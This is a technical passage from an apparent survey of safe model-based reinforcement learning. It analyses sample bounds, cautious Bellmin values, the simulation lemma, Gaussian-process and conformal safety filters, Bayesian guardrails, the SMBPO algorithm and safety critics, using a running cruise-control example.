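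This guarantee covers the worst case, and a particular problem may need far fewer samples. In world A, the Q-values of "slow" and "fast" are 0.53 apart, so an error below 0.265 in every Q-value is enough to rank "slow" higher. With two actions in each of the three states, rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees this accuracy with about 71 million samples. An agent that knew the transitions were deterministic would need six, one for each state-action pair.

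The penalty raises the bound by widening the range of rewards. If rewards run from −C to 1, the same absolute accuracy takes (C + 1)² times as many samples. At C = 153, the earlier table's threshold for a failure horizon of 500 steps, that is nearly 24,000 times as many. The agent needs this accuracy to choose well among safe actions, whose values the penalty leaves unchanged. Recognising an unsafe action takes less accuracy, because the gap between safe and unsafe values also grows with C.

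Azar and colleagues also claimed a matching lower bound, meaning that no algorithm can improve on this number by more than a constant factor. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, report gaps in the proof published in 2013. They prove a replacement bound for finding a near-optimal policy when the agent fixes the number of samples for each pair in advance. For agents that choose their samples as they go, they cite an earlier lower bound with the same third power but a smaller logarithmic factor.

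Zurek and Chen also prove that fitting a model from observed frequencies and then solving it gives both a near-optimal policy and an accurate Q∗. This holds for every meaningful choice of ε and requires the number of samples stated above, up to a constant factor. Some earlier guarantees held only above a minimum sample size, a restriction that *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) set out to remove. Others contained extra logarithmic factors.

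Plain Q-learning needs more samples. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, proved that the number it needs grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), up to logarithmic factors, and constructed a problem with four states and two actions where Q-learning cannot do better. At γ = 0.99, the extra factor is about 100. The cause is overestimation. The update takes the maximum over several noisy estimates, which tends to select one that is too high, and then passes the error on to other states. Overestimating the value of an unsafe action is also more dangerous than underestimating it.

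A modified form of Q-learning that reduces the variance of its updates achieves the third power without a transition model, so the gap does not show that learning efficiently requires one. Plain Q-learning also achieves the third power when there is only one action and therefore no maximum to take. Li and colleagues also extended their fourth-power upper bound to data from a single continuous run. All these theorems concern the number of samples, and a sample that ends in a crash counts the same as any other.

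### Simple dynamics and complicated values

Another possible advantage of a model is that the dynamics may be simpler than Q∗. Suppose the state is a number x between 0 and 1, and the next state is 2x, or 2x − 1 if 2x is at least 1. The reward is 1 if x is at least one half and 0 otherwise, and there is only one action. A learner can fit T with two line segments. Each step moves the binary digits of x one place to the left, so the nth reward is the nth digit of the starting state. The discounted sum of the first ten rewards therefore has a separate value on each of 1,024 intervals, and a learner that fits this sum directly needs a function with about that many pieces.

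Dong, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved a stronger result for problems where the agent has a real choice. They constructed one-dimensional problems whose dynamics have only a few linear pieces, but whose Q∗ and optimal policy have a number of pieces that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). For the braking car, by contrast, both the dynamics and the boundary of the irrecoverable states are simple, since the stopping distance is the squared speed divided by twice the deceleration.

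Q∗ also contains information about the dynamics. In a deterministic problem, anyone who knows Q∗ and the rewards can rearrange the Bellman equation to find the value of the next state:

value of s′ = [Q∗(s, a) − r(s, a)] / γ

For "fast" in world A this gives (−0.53 − 1)/0.9 = −1.7. Only "committed" has this value, so we can infer from Q∗ that "fast" leads there. The method fails when several states have the same value, but a second task with different rewards may distinguish them.

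*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals that take many steps, an observer can recover approximate transition probabilities from its choices. The approximation improves as the agent becomes more reliable and the goals become longer. The theorem assumes a finite environment in which every state can be reached from every other, so it does not cover world A, where nothing leads out of "crash". It also does not apply to an agent that is good at only one task. For example, an agent that always goes slow is optimal in world A, but an observer could not learn from its behaviour what follows "committed".

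### What can replace a dangerous trial

A designer with enough prior knowledge can remove the need for dangerous trials. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor*, describe a supervisor that checks each action a learning agent proposes. The supervisor has the true transition function and a bounded set that contains every possible disturbance. The designer also computes in advance a set of states from which a backup controller always respects the constraints and eventually returns to the set. At each step, the supervisor considers the permitted actions that lead into this set under every possible disturbance and picks the one closest to the proposed action. If no such action exists, the backup controller takes over. Fang and colleagues prove that the system never violates its constraints, provided that a suitable action exists at the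 first step. The agent can then run Q-learning without a single failure, because the designer has already supplied the dynamics and the bounds on the disturbances.

A weaker assumption is that similar states behave alike. Engineers can measure a car's stopping distance on an empty road and use the result when a pedestrian is ahead, because the brakes work the same way in both situations. In a table of Q-values, the two situations are unrelated entries, and the empty road never produces a penalty. A learned transition model can apply the measurement from the empty road to the one with the pedestrian, which is perhaps the best argument for learning a model. The transfer fails if the empty road was dry and the other road is wet.

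A limit on how fast conditions change can make similarity precise. Suppose a robot measures its safety margin at one point, and the margin can shrink by at most 0.5 for each metre it moves. A margin of 2 then guarantees safety within four metres, and the robot can take its next measurement anywhere in that range. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) uses a statistical version of this idea for deterministic, finite problems. A Gaussian process predicts values at untried points from measurements elsewhere, with a margin of error for each prediction. The algorithm starts from a set of points known to be safe and tries only state-action pairs already known to satisfy the safety constraint. Its test case was a rover exploring an unknown map.

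The agent must also be able to get back from where it explores. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out that the usual guarantees for exploration tend to assume ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other. Most physical systems are not ergodic because they would break before the agent had explored much. They therefore limit exploration to a subset of policies guaranteed to preserve the ability to return. In simulated exploration of Martian terrain, their method explored better than classical ones. They note that such exploration may be suboptimal. For example, an agent that refuses to go fast until it is sure it can return never finds the reward in world B.

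The remaining option is to ask for help, as the agent can in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). At each step, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff for a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Even a small constant risk is too much over many steps, since an agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps.

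The paper aims for an agent whose chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's as the number of steps grows, while the proportion of steps on which it asks the mentor approaches zero. Both aims also depend on similarity between inputs. If every input were unrelated to all earlier ones, the mentor's past answers would be useless, and the agent would have to keep asking or guessing. In the cruise example, one question is enough, because the same input returns at every step and a mentor who knows the road will answer "slow" in world A and "fast" in world B. The agent does not learn the reason for the answer, and it inherits the mentor's mistakes. If an overcautious mentor answers "slow" in world B, an agent that copies the answer stays safe but earns nothing.

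## Proofs with a learned and imperfect model

An agent can also learn the dynamics from its own experience, but its model will be wrong in places. Thomas and colleagues therefore have the model predict a set of possible next states, and the agent plans for the worst state in the set. If the set always contains the true next state, a version of Lemma 3.1 holds even though the agent doesn't know the dynamics.

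### The Bellmin operator

A set-valued model predicts a set of possible next states T̂(s, a) for each state s and action a. Thomas and colleagues call the model calibrated if the true next state T(s, a) belongs to T̂(s, a) for every state and action, including those the agent has never tried. A model that always predicts the set of all states is calibrated but useless, because its predictions include a crash after every action. A useful model predicts small sets where there is data and larger ones elsewhere.

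The agent computes its Q-values from a modified Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over s′ in T̂(s, a) of [ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

As before, a violation leads to an endless series of rewards of −C. The right-hand side defines the Bellmin operator, which turns one guess at the Q-values into the next. The agent still picks its best action in each state but assumes that every transition goes as badly as the model allows.

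The operator is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d for every state and action. Then the values of the best action in any state also differ by at most d, and so do the minimums of these values over any set of states. Multiplying by γ shrinks the difference to at most γd. Applying the operator repeatedly therefore leads to the same fixed point from any starting guess, and the values at this fixed point are the agent's cautious values.

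If the model is calibrated, a cautious value is never higher than the true Q∗ value. When the ordinary Bellman update and the Bellmin update start from the same guess, the Bellmin result is nowhere higher after one pass, because the set contains the true next state and the minimum over the set cannot exceed that state's value. This remains true on later passes because lowering the guess never raises the result.

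Theorem 3.1 combines this lower bound with the penalty. When C is large enough, Q∗ is below r_min/(1 − γ) for every unsafe action, and the cautious value is lower still. So if some action in the current state has a cautious value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the action with the highest cautious value must be safe. The agent can check this condition with its own model, without knowing T.

The theorem takes its penalty from Lemma 3.1, so it has the same error in the exponent and also needs H∗ + 1 in place of H∗. With a perfect model, the cautious values equal Q∗, so at C = 0.15 the printed version would certify "fast" in the cruise example, even though "fast" leads to a crash.

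### Caution in the cruise example

Now let C = 0.3, and suppose an agent has only ever gone slow and does not know whether it is in world A or world B. Its model is exact except in "committed", where it predicts the set {cruise, crash}. This set contains the true next state in both worlds, so the model is calibrated in both.

The value of "crash" is −0.3/(1 − 0.9) = −3, which is lower than the value of "cruise". The agent therefore assumes that "committed" leads to "crash", which makes "committed" worth 1 + 0.9 · (−3) = −1.7. "Fast" is then worth 1 + 0.9 · (−1.7) = −0.53.

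| State and action | Cautious value | Q∗ in world A | Q∗ in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cruise, slow | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| cruise, fast | −0.53 | −0.53 | 10 |
| committed, any | −1.7 | −1.7 | 10 |

The cautious value of "slow" is exactly r_min/(1 − γ), so the theorem certifies it and the agent stays safe. In world B, though, the agent gives up a return of 10. It also never learns that "fast" was harmless, because only a visit to "committed" could shrink the predicted set. No learning algorithm can do well in both worlds, and an agent with a calibrated model puts safety first. If the model had predicted only {cruise}, it would not have been calibrated in world A, and the agent would have crashed there.

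Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the sets must be large far from the data, so the cautious values may be too low for any action to pass the test. They consider it plausible that some action passes in states the agent has already visited.

When no action passes, the agent may act dangerously rather than too carefully. Suppose it is also unsure about "slow" and predicts {cruise, crash}. The cautious value of "slow" falls to 0.9 · (−3) = −2.7, while "fast" stays at −0.53. The agent now goes fast, which is fatal in world A. It prefers a certain crash to a possible one because the certain crash comes one step later, after it has collected two rewards.

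A certified action can lead directly to this situation because the theorem covers only one decision at a time. For example, suppose a starting state has a single action that earns 1 and leads to "cruise". The cautious value of this action is 1 + 0.9 · (−0.53) = 0.52, so it passes the test because the reward of 1 outweighs the low value of "cruise". The action is safe, since the agent could go slow from then on, but the agent goes fast on the next step.

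One remedy is to leave task rewards out of the test. If they are all zero, an action has a cautious value of zero only when the agent can avoid a violation whatever happens within the predicted sets. The agent then has another such action in every state that may follow, so the guarantee carries over to the next step. The agent can choose the most rewarding of these actions.

Planning for the worst case at every step can also be more pessimistic than the agent's ignorance requires. For example, a robot in a narrow corridor might not know whether its steering is reversed. It could find out with one small movement, but the Bellmin operator still allows for both possibilities at every step.

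Thomas and colleagues suggest collecting the mean predictions of an ensemble to obtain sets in practice. In a continuous state space, a few predicted points will almost never include the exact next state, so these sets are not calibrated in the strict sense. The algorithm they tested also averages over the ensemble instead of taking the minimum.

### The simulation lemma

Many learned models predict probabilities, and these are usually slightly wrong everywhere. The simulation lemma bounds how much these errors can distort a policy's value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the lemma to work on efficient exploration.

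Assume that for every state and action, the model's L1 error, the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of all next states, is at most ε. The model adds as much probability to some next states as it removes from others, so it misplaces at most ε/2. Also assume that the model's rewards are exact and lie between 0 and r_max.

For a fixed policy, let Δ be the largest difference in any state between the policy's value in the model and its value in reality. Looking one step ahead, this difference has two sources. The value of the next state may be wrong by up to Δ, which contributes at most γΔ. The model also misplaces up to ε/2 of the probability, and since values range from 0 to r_max/(1 − γ), this contributes at most γ(ε/2) · r_max/(1 − γ). Therefore

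Δ ≤ γΔ + γεr_max / [2(1 − γ)]

and solving for Δ gives the lemma:

Δ ≤ γεr_max / [2(1 − γ)²]

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and r_max = 1, the bound is 49.5, and the highest possible value is 100. The model misplaces only half a per cent of the probability at each step, yet its estimate of a policy's value may be wrong by about half the full range. As *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), and errors in the predicted rewards matter less than errors in the transitions, because reward errors add up over the horizon only once.

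Lobel and Parr show that the lemma overstates the damage. Its proof lets the model misplace another ε/2 of the probability at every step, until the total exceeds 100 per cent. They track the overlap between the predicted and true distributions instead, which is at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ after t steps. With exact rewards between 0 and 1, this gives

Δ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/[1 − γ(1 − ε/2)]

For the same numbers, the bound is 33.1 instead of 49.5. Lobel and Parr prove with a two-state example that no better bound is possible. One state earns 1 per step and the other earns 0. In one version of the process, the agent always stays in its current state, while in the other it slips from the good state into the bad one with probability ε/2 per step. If the model has no slips but the real process does, the agent expects a return of 100 and gets 66.9, a difference equal to the bound. In a safety problem, the slip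 could be a rare accident that is missing from the model.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that further progress must come from how a model is trained, since tighter analysis can add little. Training matters partly because the lemma uses the model's largest error anywhere. A second version in the 2022 survey instead adds the model's bias to a measure of how far the evaluated policy departs from the one that collected the data. If an agent has always gone slow, its model may have a small bias on the agent's own data, but a policy that goes fast departs from that data completely.

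### What a penalty does to the error

A penalty of C widens the range of rewards from r_max to r_max + C, and the lemma's bound grows in proportion. At C = 153, the threshold given earlier for a failure horizon of 500 steps, the bound rises from 49.5 to about 7,600.

A larger penalty also widens the gap between safe and unsafe actions, but the correct ranking is guaranteed only if the gap is more than twice the error, because an agent might underrate a safe action and overrate an unsafe one. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and an unlimited penalty, Lobel and Parr's bound guarantees the correct ranking only if ε is below about 1.6 per cent for a failure horizon of 10 steps, or about 0.007 per cent for 500 steps. If ε is above these limits, raising C does not restore the guarantee.

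Short forecasts are much less sensitive to model error. If ε = 0.01, the predicted and true distributions overlap by at least 0.995¹⁰, or 95.1 per cent, after ten steps, so the predicted probability of a violation within those steps is off by at most 4.9 percentage points, whatever the penalty. Over 100 steps, this bound grows to 39 points. This supports Thomas and colleagues' reliance on a short failure horizon, at least when each forecast only has to separate near-certain failure from near-certain safety.

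Accurate short-term forecasts are weaker support for safety when a small risk recurs at every step. If the model predicts no risk and the true risk is half a per cent per step, each ten-step forecast underestimates the chance of failure by only 4.9 percentage points, but the agent has a 99 per cent chance of failing within 1,000 steps.

The L1 error is also a poor measure for deterministic dynamics. If a model predicts a car's position wrongly by one millimetre, it puts all the probability on the wrong state, so its L1 error is 2, the maximum. The L1 error would be the same if the prediction were wrong by a kilometre. For continuous systems, a guarantee needs an error measure based on the distance between the predicted state and the true one.

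### Gaussian processes

Much of this work starts from *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* by Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017). They consider deterministic dynamics made up of a known approximate model and an unknown error, and fit a Gaussian process to noisy measurements. For each state and action, the Gaussian process gives a predicted next state and an uncertainty σ. Their central assumption is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within βσ of the prediction for all states and actions at once, and after any number of measurements.

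The states within that distance form a calibrated set with probability 1 − δ. The size of the multiplier β depends on how smooth the true dynamics are, which the designer has to assume in advance. Berkenkamp and colleagues also require a limit on how fast the dynamics and the policy can change between nearby states. They point out that safe learning of this kind would be impossible without this limit, since a slight change of policy could drastically change the behaviour.

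They define safety as stability, meaning that the state must remain in a region from which the policy brings it back to a target, such as the upright position of a pendulum. They test this with a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, like the energy of a mechanical system. If v decreases at every step throughout the region where v is at most c, a state that starts in that region stays there and eventually reaches the target.

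With a learned model, v has to decrease for every next state that the model's uncertainty allows. For example, let v be the distance to the target, and suppose the system is at distance 1 and the model predicts a next distance of 0.8. If the uncertainty is 0.15, the next distance is at most 0.95, so the state passes. If the uncertainty is 0.25, the next distance could be 1.05, so the state fails. A computer cannot check infinitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues check a grid and require v to decrease by an extra margin that covers the points in between.

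They prove that if all grid points in the region pass, the region is safe under the current policy with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent can then look for the policy with the largest certified region. With the same probability, every region it certifies during learning is safe. Under further assumptions about the Gaussian process, they also prove that the agent can collect data inside the region and enlarge it without ever leaving it. In simulation, the agent improved a neural-network policy for an inverted pendulum, and the pendulum never fell.

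The designer still has to supply the Lyapunov function and an initial policy that is stable in some small region. The grid is another obstacle, because the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At a hundred points per variable, a simple pendulum, which has two variables, needs 10,000 points, and a system with 11 variables needs 10²².

### A shield with a backup policy

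*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids the grid by checking only the path ahead. The designer provides a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region that this controller never leaves under any permitted disturbance. At each step, a safety filter called a shield uses the Gaussian process to predict what would happen if the agent took its proposed action once and the backup controller then took over. The prediction is an ellipsoid of likely states for each of the next N steps. If all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant set, the shield allows the action. Otherwise it uses the backup controller.

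The argument for safety is inductive. The agent starts in the invariant set, and the shield allows an action only after confirming that the backup controller can return the system to that set. The agent can therefore always return. Each check may be wrong with some small probability, and the probability of any failure is at most the sum of these probabilities. In a test with a tolerance of 0.0001 per step and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety was therefore 0.90.

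The proof requires smooth dynamics, a well-calibrated Gaussian process, and predictions that stay close to a normal distribution throughout the forecast. Goodall and Belardinelli checked the last assumption empirically and found that it held broadly in most of the test environments. Normal distributions allow the shield to calculate its ellipsoids directly. Checking by random simulation would require about 46,000 imagined rollouts per decision for a tolerance of 0.0001 and 99 per cent confidence, according to a formula that Goodall and Belardinelli cite.

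The ellipsoids are smaller than the theorem requires because Goodall and Belardinelli take their radius from the normal distribution of a single variable. For a tolerance of 0.00001, that radius is about 4.3 standard deviations. In a system with four state variables, such as a cart balancing a pole, an ellipsoid of this radius leaves out 0.11 per cent of the probability, more than 100 times the tolerance. A radius of 5.3 standard deviations would fix this. The smaller radius is enough for a single flat boundary, but not for several boundaries at once or for a whole sequence of predictions.

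Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks with five runs each. At the end of training, none of the shielded agents violated the constraints. Violations did occur early in training, before the Gaussian process was well calibrated, so the guarantee did not hold during that period. On the largest task, a hopping robot with 11 state variables, the robot stayed upright and collected the full survival bonus, but the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant overriding to the backup controller and the small region in which it can be verified.

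### Conformal prediction

Another way to build a set is to use the model's past errors. Conformal prediction sorts these errors by size and uses one of the largest as the margin for the next prediction. With 99 past errors and an allowed miss rate α of 2 per cent, the margin is the 98th smallest error. The next error stays within this margin with probability at least 98 per cent if the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The method assumes nothing about smoothness or how the model works.

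*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to robots with control-affine dynamics, where the next state depends linearly on the control input for a given current state. Many robots have such dynamics. The method starts from a physical model with inaccurate parameters and learns a control-affine correction, which keeps the safety calculation simple enough to solve in under a millisecond.

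Their safety condition uses a barrier function h, which is zero or positive in safe states. In their tests, h may lose at most 70 per cent of its value in one step, so it can approach zero but not cross it. The learned model predicts whether a control input satisfies this condition, and the conformal margin covers the error in that prediction. A safety filter then chooses the input closest to the one the planner proposed, subject to the condition with the margin added. Measuring the error in the safety condition itself means the filter doesn't need to bound the error in every state variable.

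Zhou and colleagues' theorem states that the true condition holds with probability at least 1 − α at each step. But a robot that learns while it moves changes both its model and the states it visits, so its errors are not exchangeable. Zhou and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version, which adjusts the margin after each step according to whether the last error exceeded it. This adjustment controls how often errors exceed the margin over a long run, but not the probability that one will do so at a given moment. For example, the robot's first visit to a new and dangerous region may produce a larger error than any before, and the margin adapts only afterwards.

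Even with a valid guarantee of 98 per cent at each step, the chance of no miss over 50 independent steps would be only 36 per cent. A miss need not cause a violation, however, and the simulated results were much better than this. Zhou and colleagues ran each task 100 times with α = 0.02 and counted a run as safe only if h stayed positive throughout training.

| Method | Cart and pole, safe runs | Quadrotor, safe runs |
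|---|---|---|
| Learned model, no safety filter (an earlier method, LC³) | 0% | 0% |
| Safety filter without the conformal margin | 19% | 0% |
| Safety filter with the conformal margin | 100% | 98% |

Nearly all the improvement in safety came from the margin, although the violations without it were small. On the cart and pole, the lowest value of h averaged −0.013 without the margin and 0.042 with it. Ignoring even a small model error can therefore make a safety filter fail when the system operates close to the boundary. Zhou and colleagues leave trials on physical robots to future work.

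### Bounding harm over many possible models

The sets described so far surround a single prediction. An agent can instead keep a list of complete models and track which ones remain plausible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use such a list to bound the probability of harm when the true model is unknown. They call each candidate a theory, which in a Markov decision process can be a transition model. Each theory has a prior probability, which the agent updates to a posterior by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. A guardrail, a kind of safety filter, rejects an action if a sufficiently plausible theory predicts too much harm.

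For independent observations from a fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1. After enough observations, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as the true theory. The proposition does not specify how many observations are enough. It also assumes independent data, which an agent does not collect when its actions change what it sees next.

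A separate result covers dependent data. It relies on the true theory being unlikely ever to lose most of its initial weight. Because the observations come from the true theory, the expected value of 1 divided by its posterior probability never increases. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior.

The agent can discard implausible theories with little risk of losing the true one. It ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, the true theory always stays on the list with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is on the list, the highest harm probability under any listed theory is an upper bound on the true harm probability. Unlike the Bellmin operator,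 this method can rule out a theory permanently, so the robot in the corridor would need only a few movements to learn how its steering works.

In the cruise example, the two theories are world A and world B. Harm has to mean a crash within two steps, because the next state, "committed", is not itself a crash. An agent that goes slow sees the same thing in both worlds, so its posterior stays equal to its prior. Suppose it gives each world a prior of one half. With δ = 0.1, any α below 0.05 keeps both worlds on the list, and the guardrail blocks "fast" because a crash is certain in world A. If the prior for world A is only 1 per cent, an agent that uses α = 0.04 drops world A at once, goes fast, and crashes if world A is the true one. It would need an α below 0.001 to be protected.

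The bound thus holds only if a countable list contains the true theory and the designer knows a lower limit on that theory's prior probability. Real dynamics usually have continuous parameters, such as the friction of a road, so any countable list may omit the exact truth. Bengio and colleagues also list as open problems how to compute the posterior probabilities, how to search for the most cautious plausible theory while the agent is running, and how to correct for errors in both.

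They tested the guardrails on a simulated choice among ten actions, in which a reward above a threshold caused an explosion. The 1,024 theories had equal priors, so a guarantee at δ = 0.1 required an α below about 0.0001. Over 10,000 episodes, guardrails with α close to zero prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, and the agent earned little. Guardrails with α close to 1 rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the predicted harm over all theories, which has no such guarantee.

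## Simulation tests of the 2021 algorithm against methods without a model

Thomas and colleagues presented their theorem and an algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021. They tested SMBPO on four simulated robots against several methods that learn no transition model. SMBPO earned similar or higher returns with far fewer safety violations, but some violations remained. The program also departs from the theorem in several places, one of which can make an unsafe action look better than a safe one.

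### How SMBPO learns

SMBPO extends an earlier algorithm called MBPO, which trains a policy mostly on imagined rollouts and has no special provision for safety. The agent first collects some data by acting at random, and then repeats this cycle:

1. It runs its current policy for one episode and stores the transitions.
2. It refits the ensemble to everything it has observed. Each model is a neural network that predicts a normal distribution over the next state and the reward.
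3. It recalculates C with the formula from Lemma 3.1, using the lowest and highest rewards observed so far.
4. It picks visited states at random and imagines ten steps from each under the current policy. At every step it draws one model at random from the ensemble to predict the next state.
5. It updates its Q-function, the critic, on a mixture of 10 per cent real and 90 per cent imagined transitions.
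6. It updates the policy to favour actions with high Q-values, plus the entropy bonus of soft actor-critic.

The agent uses the designer's list of violations in step 5. For a transition from s to s′, the critic's target is r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is −C/(1 − γ) if s′ is on the list and the critic's own estimate of the value of s′ otherwise. The same rule applies to imagined states, so an imagined crash lowers the value of the actions that led to it, even if the agent has never crashed.

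Thomas and colleagues set γ to 0.99 in all experiments. They tried rollouts of five and ten steps and kept ten, which worked slightly better. With ten steps standing in for the unknown failure horizon, the formula for C becomes

−C = r_min − 0.106 · (r_max − r_min)

A violation is therefore only a little worse than receiving the lowest observed reward forever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a violation is worth −10.6 and the best possible return is 100. The designer does not have to tune C by hand. But the formula is meant for failures that are known to be certain, and the penalty may be too small when only some of the models predict a failure.

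### Averaging over the models

Theorem 3.1 requires the agent to plan for the worst next state that its model allows. SMBPO instead averages over the ensemble, because its critic minimises squared error, which is lowest at the mean of conflicting targets. Thomas and colleagues report that averaging worked better in practice than taking the minimum, probably because the minimum was too conservative and hindered exploration.

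The cruise example shows what averaging can do to safety. Let C = 0.3, and suppose the agent is in world A and has two models. Both are exact except in "committed", where one predicts "crash" and the other predicts "cruise". Under the Bellmin operator, "fast" is worth −0.53 and "slow" is worth 0, so the agent goes slow. Under averaging, let V be the value of "cruise". If "fast" is the best action there,

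V = 1 + 0.9 · [1 + 0.9 · (½ · (−3) + ½ · V)]

which gives V = 1.15. This is the value of "fast", while "slow" is worth 0.9 · 1.15 = 1.04. The agent goes fast and crashes, although C is above the exact threshold of 0.235 and one of its two models predicted the crash.

A larger penalty would prevent this. Going slow forever is worth 0, and "fast" is worth less than 0 when 1.9 − 4.05C is negative, so safety requires C > 0.469, twice the exact threshold. If only one of N models predicts the crash, the average includes only 1/N of the penalty, so C must be N times as large as with a perfect model, or about 1.17 for five models and 2.35 for ten. If none of the models predicts the crash, no penalty is large enough to prevent it.

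Drawing a new model at every step reduces the problem. If the agent kept one model for a whole rollout, the optimistic model would predict a return of 10 for going fast forever, and C would have to exceed 1.47. With a new draw at each step, every imagined visit to "committed" brings a new risk of a crash.

At SMBPO's own settings, the agent can choose a risky action even when most of its models predict a crash. Suppose some models predict that the action leads to a crash, worth −10.6, and the rest predict that it leads to the start of a perfect run, worth 100. If the safe alternative is worth 0, the agent takes the risk unless more than 90 per cent of the models predict the crash. If the safe alternative is worth 80, it still takes the risk when fewer than 18 per cent do.

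The critic consists of two Q-networks, and the agent uses the lower of their estimates. This protects against overestimated values, but not against wrong predictions of the next state. If a crash is missing from the imagined data, neither network will learn about it.

The algorithm also departs from the theorem by using rollouts of finite length. A violation can take H∗ + 1 steps to occur after an unsafe action, so a ten-step rollout is certain to reach it only if H∗ is at most nine. If the rollout ends before the violation, the agent relies on the critic's estimate for the last imagined state, which may be unlike any state in the data. Longer rollouts would cover longer failure horizons but accumulate more prediction error. Rollouts also follow the current policy, so they mostly show the consequences of actions that the policy already favours.

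Thomas and colleagues also did not show that the ensemble is calibrated. All of its models learn from the same transitions, so in an unfamiliar region they may all make the same mistake, and even the worst prediction would then be too optimistic. The policy also remains random during training, and Massiani and colleagues later proved that no finite penalty removes all risk from such a policy. Theorem 3.1 explains the design of SMBPO, but for these reasons it does not guarantee the algorithm's safety.

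### Estimating risk from experience

SMBPO's rivals in the experiment estimate risk directly from what has happened to the agent. They rely on a safety critic, a second Q-function that predicts violations instead of rewards. It satisfies the equation

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

where c is 1 if s is a violation and 0 otherwise, γ_risk is a separate discount factor, and a′ is the action that the current policy takes next. The agent fits this function to observed transitions, as in Q-learning. If a violation is certain to occur k steps after an action, the estimated risk should be γ_risk to the power k.

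In world A, with γ_risk = 0.9, the risk is 0.9 in the state "committed" and 0.81 for the action "fast". The risk of "slow" depends on what the agent does afterwards. If it always goes slow, the risk is 0. If it chooses between "slow" and "fast" by coin toss at every step, the risk of "slow" is 0.66, because the agent will probably go fast soon. A safety critic trained on a reckless policy can therefore assign a high risk to a harmless action.

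*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) deals with this problem by training the critic on the behaviour of a policy that the critic already restricts. Safety Q-functions for RL (SQRL), the method it introduces, samples several actions, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold ε, and chooses among the rest. If every sampled action exceeds ε, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The estimate for "slow" is then based on a future in which the filter blocks "fast", so it falls to 0.

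SQRL has two phases. The agent first practises in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator or a slow-moving robot under supervision, and tries actions just below the risk threshold to find out where the boundary lies. It then learns a new, harder task with the safety critic in place. In simulation, a four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to walk at 0.4. It fell in about 5 per cent of attempts during the second phase, roughly a third as often as a robot trained with soft actor-critic. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, SQRL's failure rate was about 1 per cent. When a simulated hand learned to rotate a cube, SQRL dropped it less often than every other method tested, but soft actor-critic performed the task better. These rates don't include failures in the practice phase.

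Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the agent respects the risk limit throughout the second phase, but only under strong assumptions, which they do not claim hold in their experiments. The safety critic must be exact for every state and action in the practice data, and those data must cover everything the agent meets later. Every state that is not a violation must also have an action that can lead to another non-violating state. With deterministic transitions, this rules out irrecoverable states, including "committed" in world A, whose next state is always a crash.

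*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compares safety critics with the exact answer for a double integrator, a system in which the agent controls the acceleration of a point moving along a line. A critic trained with SQRL's rule identified most of the safe states correctly, but its accuracy depended heavily on the choice of threshold.

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a safety critic to estimate safety conservatively, and derive an upper bound on the likelihood of catastrophic failure at every training iteration. Thomas and colleagues considered including this method in their comparison but left it out because its code was not yet public.

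*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses two policies. The task policy is trained to maximize reward without regard to safety. When the estimated risk of its proposed action exceeds the threshold, a recovery policy, trained only to reduce risk, takes over. The task policy is then trained as if its own proposal had produced the result, so it learns that proposing risky actions brings no benefit. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its tasks.

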